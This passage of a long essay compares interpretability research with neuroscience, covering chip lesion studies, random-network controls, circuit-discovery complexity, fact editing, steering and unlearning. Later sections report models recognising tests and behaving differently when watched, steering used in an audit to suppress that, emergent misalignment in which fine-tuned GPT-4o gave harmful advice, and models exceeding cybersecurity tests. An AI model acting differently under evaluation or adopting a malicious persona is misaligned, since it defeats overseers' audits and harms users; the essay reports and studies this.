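| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed one obvious influence and reported a false one |
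| Dimensionality reduction (summarising all activity in a few patterns) | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | It gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

The lesions are the most instructive because they resemble ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. In a 2016 draft of the paper, they report that disabling any of 186 transistors stopped just one game. Such a transistor need not be specific to the game it stops. Suppose only Donkey Kong adds two numbers during start-up that produce a carry into the last binary digit. Breaking the transistor that handles the carry would then stop only that game, although the transistor does arithmetic.

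According to the 2016 draft, the researchers also set the number of patterns for the dimensionality reduction by hand, and picked six because it gave the most interpretable results. This is normal practice, but it means some of the tidiness in the results came from their choice.

The experiment was a little unfair to neuroscience. Nobody played the games, so the chip only went through start-up. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip could have been made to repeat a single operation. They also used each method naively, whereas a good laboratory would combine several. But the result is still strong evidence that complete data are not enough for understanding, because they had perfect recordings and a perfect wiring map and could repeat every run.

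### Testing the tools

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster thinks the paper left out the most promising experiment. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, which would soon show how transistors work. Repeating this on small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and on larger groups, the adder. This would probably work on the chip if someone knew which transistors to group together. There are about 10⁵² ways to choose 20 of the 3,510 transistors, but the wiring map would rule out nearly all of them because the chip's designers kept related parts together. Benster concedes that nobody knows whether the brain is also divided into modules.

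Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test the tools on artificial networks rather than chips. An artificial network is more like a brain because it learned its task and its units add up weighted inputs. A researcher would apply a tool to the network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and run the experiment most likely to refute it. If the prediction fails, the tool has led the researcher to a wrong explanation. With a brain, that experiment is often impossible, and neuroscientists can blame a surprising result on some region they did not record.

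Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since a researcher who already knows the answer may reach it without the tool's help. The alternative is to build networks whose workings are already known. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which turns a short readable program into the weights of a small language-model-style network. Researchers can then check a tool's results against the known answer, as Jonas and Kording did, but these networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool could work on them and fail on trained networks. It makes sense to use both approaches, because trained networks are more realistic but come with no known answer to check against.

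Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau later made the proposal together in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. They think the most important thing to learn from applying neuroscience's methods to artificial networks is how good the methods are. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks that already cast doubt on a long-held assumption in neuroscience, that if a neuron responds much more strongly to one stimulus than to others, it must matter for the task. Saphra's example of the cat neurons also casts doubt on this.

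Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran a similar check in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Neuroscientists often support a model of the brain by showing that it reproduces recordings from real neurons. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with networks whose design they knew and tested whether the usual comparisons would identify the right design. The success rate varied a great deal, depending partly on which images they showed the networks.

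Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, found a clear case of a misleading match between language models and the brain. Models trained only on text can predict activity in brain regions that process the sounds of speech. The models had information about word length, and longer written words usually have more sounds. When her team removed that information from a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

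Toneva concludes that neuroscientists should treat an AI model as a model organism, like a mouse or a fruit fly, which they must study and alter before they can learn anything from it. Her team also adjusts language models to match brain recordings of people listening to stories. The adjusted models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories, which suggests that they learned more than the quirks of a few listeners. Lindsay goes further, and The Transmitter reports that she wants to merge these disciplines into a single field and expects neuroscience to benefit most.

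Toneva's team noticed the problem with word length only because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. Interpretability researchers who find a feature that seems to track deception have no comparable knowledge to check it against.

### The worm and the fly

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the connections between all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, after more than a decade of tracing them by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, even with this map, nobody can fully explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

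The map did help with narrow questions. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it, and killed chosen neurons with a laser, to find the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch. But the map does not show how strong each connection is, and it does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections. So the worm is hard to explain partly because data are missing.

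Research on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In October 2024 a consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to begin feeding. Experiments on living flies largely confirmed these predictions.

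Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used wiring data from the fly's visual system to build a network model of 64 cell types. They fixed the connections to match the data and trained the unknown connection strengths so that the network could detect motion. Its simulated neurons behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on recordings of neural activity.

Both fly teams started with a good idea of what the neurons they studied were for. The assumption that a circuit detects motion made up for much of what they hadn't measured about each connection. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can measure every connection in a model but often don't know what a given part is for.

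### A dead salmon and its successors

In a 2009 study, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead 18-inch Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A region of its brain appeared to respond, but according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the activity disappeared when the team applied a standard statistical correction.

Researchers divide a brain scan into small blocks and test each one. If there are 50,000 blocks and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lighting up by accident, about 50 will do so. To correct for this, researchers require stronger evidence from each block when there are more blocks. They can also check a result by scrambling the data. One team found 13 brain regions that differed between men and women during a language task, then mixed the men and women at random and found 14 regions that differed between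 the mixed groups.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe the same problem in AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions can produce plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still transforms its input in a consistent way, so the activations for a film review that contains "awful" differ from those for one that contains "wonderful". A probe can learn this difference and appear to have found the network's representation of whether a review is positive.

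Their remedy is to run the method on the trained network and on B copies of it with randomised weights. If the method does at least as well on m of the copies as on the trained network, then

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1)

estimates how often chance alone would produce such a good result. Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model, and 20 randomised copies. Probes for whether a review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. In a different model, probes for the location of places passed in the final layers.

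The test is easy to run, and there is little excuse for skipping it, but with only 20 copies it could easily miss a real effect. If no copy matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 4.8%, just under the usual threshold of 5%. If one copy matches by chance, p rises to 9.5%. Using more copies would fix this and would take little compute for a small model.

Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". They want anyone proposing an explanation to state which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how its errors will be measured. They also want researchers to report a range of explanations that fit, as a medical trial reports a range for a drug's effect. This is good advice, but it exposes another problem. Several explanations of a trained network may fit equally well, and a comparison with random networks cannot solve that.

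### Several explanations that all fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an attempt to count the explanations that fit a network. The researchers trained tiny networks to compute logic gates, then looked for every circuit that reproduced the behaviour and every interpretation of each circuit. The number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with the circuit's size. Méloux and colleagues take this work as evidence that incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

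An invented example shows how. A network has to answer whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on (1 for on, 0 for off). It has four units:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| P | A + B, but at most 1 |
| Q | A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| R | A − B, or 0 if that is negative |
| S | B − A, or 0 if that is negative |

The output is 0.5(P − Q) + 0.5(R + S), and the network answers yes if this is above 0.25. It answers correctly for all four combinations of on and off inputs. If a researcher silences R and S, the network still gets all four right, so she reports that it checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are. A colleague who silences P and Q also gets four right answers, and reports that the network checks for an input that is on while the other is off.

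The two accounts give different answers on some new inputs. If A and B are both 0.5, the network and the circuit of P and Q output yes, but the circuit of R and S outputs no. If A is 1 and B is 0.7, each circuit alone gives 0.15 and outputs no, but together they give 0.30 and the network outputs yes. Both circuits are real parts of the network, but neither alone fully explains its behavior.

The localisation illusions that Gershman warns about are a related problem. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how one can arise. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, u and d. The first, u, is 1 when the prompt mentions Dallas and −1 when it mentions Oakland, but later layers don't use it. The second, d, would push the answer towards Austin, but it is always 0 on normal prompts. The activations (u, d) are therefore (1, 0) for Dallas and (−1, 0) for Oakland.

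A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by copying the Dallas run's value along it into the Oakland run. Dallas scores 0.5 along that direction and Oakland −0.5, so the copy adds (1, 1) to the Oakland activations and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This makes d equal 1, and the model answers Austin. The copy has activated a pathway that the model does not normally use, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the model stores the state in this direction.

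With full access, someone who suspects this can record d on thousands of ordinary prompts and see that it never changes. But researchers who could see every number in the models still disagree about how much such cases matter. Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion would also cover explanations that everyone considers correct, and they attributed the illusions found in practice to how the experiments were set up.

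### Why nobody can check every circuit

In a tiny network, researchers can avoid the problem by examining every possible circuit. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the problem. In a typical circuit query, researchers want to know whether a network contains a set of at most k units that reproduces the network's output on a given input when all other units are silenced. Other queries are for the smallest such set, or for one that works on many inputs.

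Checking one proposed set of units takes a single run, but a network of n units has 2ⁿ sets. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take about 13 days for 40 units and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that for many of these queries, probably no fast algorithm works on every network. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of network. They depend on a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe, and every known method needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Their earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, shows that even approximate answers to basic queries can be infeasible to compute. The theorems already assume that the searcher can see and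 change every unit, so full access does not remove the difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reaches a similar result for finding the smallest change to an input that would alter a network's answer.

These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. The proofs usually construct a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, so that finding the circuit would solve the puzzle. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three units is hard in the same sense, yet developers now train networks with billions of weights. In their slides, Adolfi and colleagues state the hope behind much of the field, that networks might carry out their abilities through small circuits. If so, a clever search could find those circuits even though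 an exhaustive search is infeasible.

The comparison with training is only partly reassuring. A developer knows that training worked because the model does well on text it has not seen. A researcher who finds a circuit has no similar score to rule out a different or smaller circuit that does equally well.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some weaker queries are easy. For example, a researcher can put the units in a fixed order and silence more and more of them until the answer changes. The unit whose silencing changes the answer is necessary, given the units still active. By repeatedly halving the range, she can find such a unit among a million in about 20 runs. A different order may lead her to a different unit, so the result is correct but may not be the only correct one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

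### What full access leaves undone

Full access removes the shortage of data that has held back neuroscience. The experiment on the chip suggests that this shortage caused only part of the field's delay, because standard methods produced very little understanding even with complete data. The work on the worm and the fly suggests that it was still a substantial part. Lindsey and colleagues had access to every weight of Claude 3.5 Haiku and still got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

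Even with access to every part of a network, researchers find that too many explanations fit the data, and they have no agreed test for choosing between them. Access does make bad explanations easier to expose, as it did with the localisation illusions and the random-network artefacts.

Biologists who predict protein shapes solved a similar problem in 1994 by starting a regular contest. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and teams predict them blind. AlphaFold's success in 2020 convinced other scientists largely because it came in that contest. An interpretability contest would also have to bar teams from running the model, since anyone with its weights can predict its behaviour perfectly that way. Teams would have to write down what the model will do on secret prompts using only their explanation of it, and then beat a rival who had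 only read a sample of its past answers.

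## Does the ability to edit a network turn understanding into control?

Researchers can change any part of a network as easily as they can read it. Optimists see the ability to make changes as the larger advantage, because a doctor who understands a disease may still be unable to treat it, while a developer who understands a network can change its parameters directly.

This argument contains two claims, that editing gives developers control over what a model does and that understanding the model leads to better edits than trial and error would. Each claim needs its own evidence, because editing could give control without any understanding, as deep brain stimulation does for tremor.

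### Cheap, exact and reversible

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists editing among the advantages interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Before a neuroscientist can use optogenetics, she has to insert a foreign gene into the cells and deliver light to them. An interpretability researcher can set any neuron to any value with a line of code, or change a single weight. Olah gives some early examples. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues silenced neurons in an image-generating network, and trees or windows disappeared from its pictures. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues silenced features in a game-playing program, which could then no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

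Developers can also undo a bad edit to a network, whereas Jesse Gelsinger's doctors could not remove the virus they had given him. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy before an edit takes only minutes.

Restriction enzymes and CRISPR gave molecular biologists control because once they knew a sequence, they also knew where to cut. If the same is true of neural networks, researchers who know where a model stores a fact or a habit also know where to edit it.

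### Two edits in detail

A steering vector is often just the difference between two averages. To make a model write more formally, a researcher can average the activations h at one layer over formal texts, average them over informal texts, and subtract:

w = mean(h over formal texts) − mean(h over informal texts)

She then adds a multiple of w each time the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

If the two averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), their difference w is (2, 0). With a strength α of 1.5, adding αw changes an activation of (0.5, 1) to (3.5, 1). The later layers run as usual, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

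Changing a stored fact means changing the weights. The best-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a weight matrix W in one layer as a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, say Paris, and Wk is what the layer retrieves about it. To make the layer retrieve a different vector v, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as intended. The added matrix is a column times a row, which mathematicians call rank one. For any other input o, the edited matrix gives

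W′o = Wo + [(k·o)/(k·k)](v − Wk)

The edit therefore works like a steering vector, v − Wk, whose strength depends on how much the input resembles Paris. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) converts changes in weights into changes in activations in the same way.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. Suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, k is (1, 1) and v is (3, 1), so that v − Wk is (2, 0). If the vector for Marseille is (1, 0), its strength is 1/2, and the layer's output for Marseille changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). This is half as large as the change for Paris. An input of (1, −1) is perpendicular to k, so its output doesn't change. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to limit this spillover.

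### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", add random noise to the subject, and copy activations from a run without the noise into the noisy run. In one example, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer's activations brings the answer back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

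In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a network helps to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced where each one seemed to be stored, and used ROME to replace it with a false answer at various layers. Many facts seemed to sit well outside the layers that ROME normally edits. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

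That second figure is a little less damning than it sounds, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, leaving hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored the edits on paraphrased prompts and neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

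Their explanation is that a fact could be stored in many layers but is stored in only some of them, so an edit to a different layer can override what the model has stored. They still find tracing useful for showing that the layers' processing of the subject's last token matters most, and ROME does work better on average when it edits at that token.

Wang and Veitch found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion weights, picked the 16 heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by steering those heads. Steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen 16.

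Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location, using a form of fine-tuning that could change only the heads being tested. The best edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning every layer, but in many cases the best edit to 16 random heads did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, none of which had scored well with the probe.

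These results make it hard to justify the effort of understanding a network in order to control it. If an edit works on about one head in five, picking heads at random takes about five attempts to find a suitable one, so a perfect map of the network would save about four attempts. A map would be far more useful in gene therapy, where each attempt takes years and may hurt a patient. Easy editing makes understanding less necessary, although optimists expect it to make understanding more useful.

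### Replacing a fact and erasing it

Changing a model's answer may not be enough when developers need to remove information such as a person's phone number or instructions for making a weapon. An edit almost anywhere in the network can change the answer, but if the old information is still in the weights, someone may get it back by asking a different question or training the model a little more.

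To test whether unlearning methods change the right weights, a researcher needs a model in which she already knows where the information is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, made such models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained the models further on text about six groups of invented people, and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to try to erase the information about three of the groups.

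Their score is roughly the chance that a method's changes pick out a weight that holds the information over one that doesn't, so blind guessing scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though the model's outputs suggested that the method had made it forget the addresses almost perfectly. A very simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

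The researchers next fine-tuned each model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly for the erased addresses. The method that was given the location leaked the fewest addresses. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well.

This is good evidence that knowing the true location would help, but the researchers knew it only because they had chosen it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not keep a fact in any particular set of weights. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start.

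Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, had to find where ordinary models look up facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier work suggested that some middle layers first look up the sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete, and that later components then extract it and put it into the answer. They found the lookup stage by training probes on successive layers and seeing where the probes could suddenly identify the sport.

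When Guo and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to the lookup layers, the edits held up better under multiple-choice questions and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The researchers suspected that such methods pick out the extraction stage and leave the underlying knowledge intact. They also compared their chosen components with random components and with random layers of the same type, which is the right control given Wang and Veitch's result.

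Other recent reports also favour choosing where to edit. *CLUE* (2025) finds that unlearning methods that first choose a location preserve more of a model's other abilities than fine-tuning methods do. *SCAN* (2026) reports that choosing components by circuit beat rival methods on almost every measure over 1,000 successive fact edits. Both groups of researchers tested their own method and judged it by the model's outputs. Part of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights.

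### What else a fact edit changes

Editing a single fact usually seems to have no side effects, but keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and the damage accumulates. According to *KLOD* (2026), researchers have seen models forget earlier edits and get worse at reasoning and at answering questions unrelated to the edited facts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. A model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions preserved much more of the models' ability, even after 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead places the weak point in directions where a model's activations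 normally vary very little, so even a small edit is large by comparison. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns weights and the second concerns activations.

Protecting the strongest directions is a case where understanding improved an edit. It required knowing something general about how edits do damage, but not where a particular fact is stored.

### Steering compared with asking

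A developer can also change a model's behavior by telling it what to do in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Christopher Potts, the defender of interpretability, is a co-author. The study used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, the model had to follow everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

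The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the question gets no credit. In a separate task, each method had to detect texts that contained the concept, with 0.5 meaning chance performance and 1 meaning perfect detection.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
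|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the table, the probe was among the best methods at recognising a concept and among the worst at producing it. Some of a probe's weights cancel background noise, like the second electrode in the hypothetical brain-computer interface. Adding those weights to a model's activations doesn't add the concept, so a probe that detects a concept well can still be a poor guide to changing the network.

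Prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make this point in *Steering LLMs?* and argue that the benchmark also underestimated sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that people put on posts in online forums, kept the best matches, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, steering with these features came close to LoRA on topics from several forums but still did worse than prompting.

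Picking the best matches shows that some features steer the model well, but it is weaker evidence that such a feature will exist for the concept a developer needs. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "*controlled* damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a model keeps accepting one kind of invalid argument, and a steering vector makes it answer "invalid". The vector may have repaired the model's reasoning, or it may just make the word "invalid" more likely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing this by applying the vector to problems the model already solves at least 95% of the time. If the model starts calling valid arguments invalid, the vector only made the word more likely. Running this check would take minutes.

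### Steering a model that suspects a test

The best-known practical use of steering is in Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda recounts that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but this was weak evidence because the model was so good at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference in activations between prompts like "you're in a test" and prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. Claude then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the audit could be informative again. Nanda points out that years of work on full reverse engineering contributed nothing to this.

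The same result is hard to get with a prompt. Real users don't write "this is not a test", and a capable model might take the statement as a sign that it is being tested. But a prompt did work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which describes a model built to produce a marker in apparent evaluations without saying that it suspects it is being evaluated. Adding a statement that the prompt was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero, more than any steering vector did. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

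*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea behind Anthropic's method. Steering two families of open models towards the "evaluation" side of such a direction made them say more often that they were being evaluated, although the effect varied between models. Strong steering made the models produce broken or empty output.

This is a problem for audits. If a steered model starts to misbehave, the steering may have removed its suspicion or just impaired the model's abilities. Auditors can check by adding random vectors of the same length instead. If those cause just as much misbehaviour, the result is not evidence that removing suspicion caused it.

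### Cases where looking inside led to a better fix

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. It gave harmful advice, for example, and said AIs should enslave humans. That June, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was most active on text about morally dubious characters. Adding it made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it made a misaligned one behave better.

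That was a real discovery, and nobody had to guess the concept in advance. But the remedy they recommended was ordinary training, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. A developer could have found that out without examining the model's internals.

A method from Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues in the summer of 2025 depended more on internal findings. They computed steering vectors for traits such as malice and flattery, and found that they could prevent a trait by adding its vector while the model trained on bad data, then removing the vector afterwards. Because the vector already pushed the model toward the trait, training shifted the weights less in that direction. Adding the vector during training did less harm to the model's general abilities than subtracting it from a finished model. A few months later, Daniel Tan and colleagues got similar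 protection by changing only the training prompts. They added an instruction that asked for the bad trait, and the trained model showed less of the trait once the instruction was removed.

Findings about how networks work internally have also improved network design. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a rival design to the transformer. He also cites vision models that were using dull patches of background as scratch space, which distorted their representation of the image. Performance improved when researchers gave the models blank tokens to use instead.

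Leo Gao's team instead trains readable models from scratch. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), it forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, which left few connections to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. The circuit alone could do the task, and removing it badly damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the surviving weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

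A sparse network might be much easier to edit, because changing one weight would affect fewer behaviours. Gao's team also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, so a researcher could in principle make a change in the readable model and transfer it to the ordinary one. So far the evidence is more about understanding these networks than controlling them.

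In the cases where understanding clearly helped, researchers rarely needed a map of the model. Chen and colleagues needed a direction and an idea about why training shifts a model along it. Guo and colleagues needed to know that recall has a lookup stage, and the designers of vision models needed a diagnosis. Where researchers knew only that a certain part of the model seemed to hold something, trial and error usually worked just as well.

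### Why cheap edits are better for science than for products

A developer who sells a model needs an edit to change one thing and leave everything else alone, for every customer, but an experimenter needs much less. Biologists learn what a gene does by breeding mice without it, even if the mice are very ill. Similarly, an edit that halves a model's fluency can show that a component matters for French, provided that a comparable edit elsewhere doesn't harm its French as much. Steering with averages scored 0.239 in *AxBench*, which is poor for a product but may be enough for a scientist to establish a cause.

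Failed edits are useful to a scientist too. Wang and Veitch's most valuable result was that editing random heads worked, which showed that an accepted method of proof was unsound. They could find this out because trying another 16 heads took almost no effort.

Edits are so easy to run that people can keep trying them until one works. A researcher who tries an edit on each of 1,024 heads will probably find some that seem to work by chance, just as some blocks of the dead salmon's brain seemed active. Researchers can prevent this by stating the hypothesis in advance or by testing a promising head again on new prompts.

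In its audit, Anthropic edited a copy of Claude, its commercial model, by steering it as a scientific experiment. The copy had to be good enough to show how the ordinary model might behave when it treated a situation as unmonitored, but it did not have to be good enough for customers to use.

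## Is there time for a science that takes decades?

Interpretability researchers can edit a network in minutes, but they may still finish their work too late to help with the models that matter most. The older sciences took decades or even centuries to get from a first observation to a useful treatment, though the figure depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

### Six intervals

The table gives dates for three events in each of six histories. The first observation is the earliest recorded sighting of what the later treatment or device worked on or through. The mechanism is the earliest account scientists still broadly accept of how that thing produces its effects. Practical control is the first treatment or device that clearly helped patients. Its date is that of US approval for hydroxyurea, insulin and saquinavir, and of the first successful use for the others.

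| Case | First observation | Mechanism | Practical control | Years from first to last | Years under other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and germs | 1676, Leeuwenhoek describes bacteria | 1876, Koch shows that one causes anthrax | 1885, rabies vaccine | 209 | 55 from Lister's lenses (1830); 265 to penicillin (1941) |
| Sickle cell disease | 1910, a doctor describes sickle-shaped blood cells | 1949, Pauling finds abnormal haemoglobin | 1998, hydroxyurea | 88 | 49 from Pauling's finding; 113 to gene editing (2023) |
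| Recombinant insulin | 1869, a chemist isolates DNA | 1966, the genetic code is complete | 1982, insulin from bacteria | 113 | 29 from the double helix (1953); 9 from the first gene copied in a plasmid (1973) |
| HIV protease inhibitors | 1985, researchers recognise the enzyme in the virus's sequence | 1988, the virus cannot infect cells without it | 1995, saquinavir | 10 | 6 from the X-ray structures (1989); 14 from the first reports of AIDS (1981) |
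| Psychiatric drugs | 1949, lithium calms guinea pigs | None agreed | 1949, lithium for mania | 0 | 33 for the neurosteroid drugs (1986 to 2019) |
| Speech interfaces | 1968, Evarts links the firing of motor cortex cells to force | None agreed | 2024, a decoder reliable enough for conversation | 56 | 15 from the first real-time synthesiser (2009); 154 from the discovery of the motor cortex (1870) |

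The starting date matters most. Molecular biology looks fast because people usually count from the double helix, which gives 29 years for insulin. But the germs row starts when someone first saw bacteria, long before anyone knew what they did. By the same rule, the insulin row has to start in 1869, when the Swiss chemist Friedrich Miescher extracted DNA from white blood cells without knowing its purpose. That makes the interval 113 years.

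The interval in the HIV row is short partly because chemists already understood enzymes similar to HIV protease. They had known pepsin, from the same family, since 1836, and counting from then gives 159 years. The sickle cell row is complicated for a different reason, since hydroxyurea treatment came more from Janet Watson's observation of newborns than from Pauling's mechanism.

All six histories in the table ended in something that worked. The table can't include sciences that have not yet produced a first treatment, because they have no end date, so it probably makes past progress look a little faster than it was.

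### The time on offer

In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist in 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the MRI might arrive three to nine years after the systems it is meant to check. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

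The goal for 2027 looks hard to reach. After incidents in which its models went beyond their cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviours at that stage "remains challenging". Auditors use many methods besides interpretability, so this doesn't test interpretability alone, but it suggests that the company was still some way from detecting most problems by any method.

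Amodei now wants more time for alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying and believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use some of that time for interpretability. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it, but he still rejected a pause.

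The delays Anthropic has announced are much shorter than a year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Together the two delays total about eight weeks, or 3% of five years. Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to a driver near a cliff in fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure.

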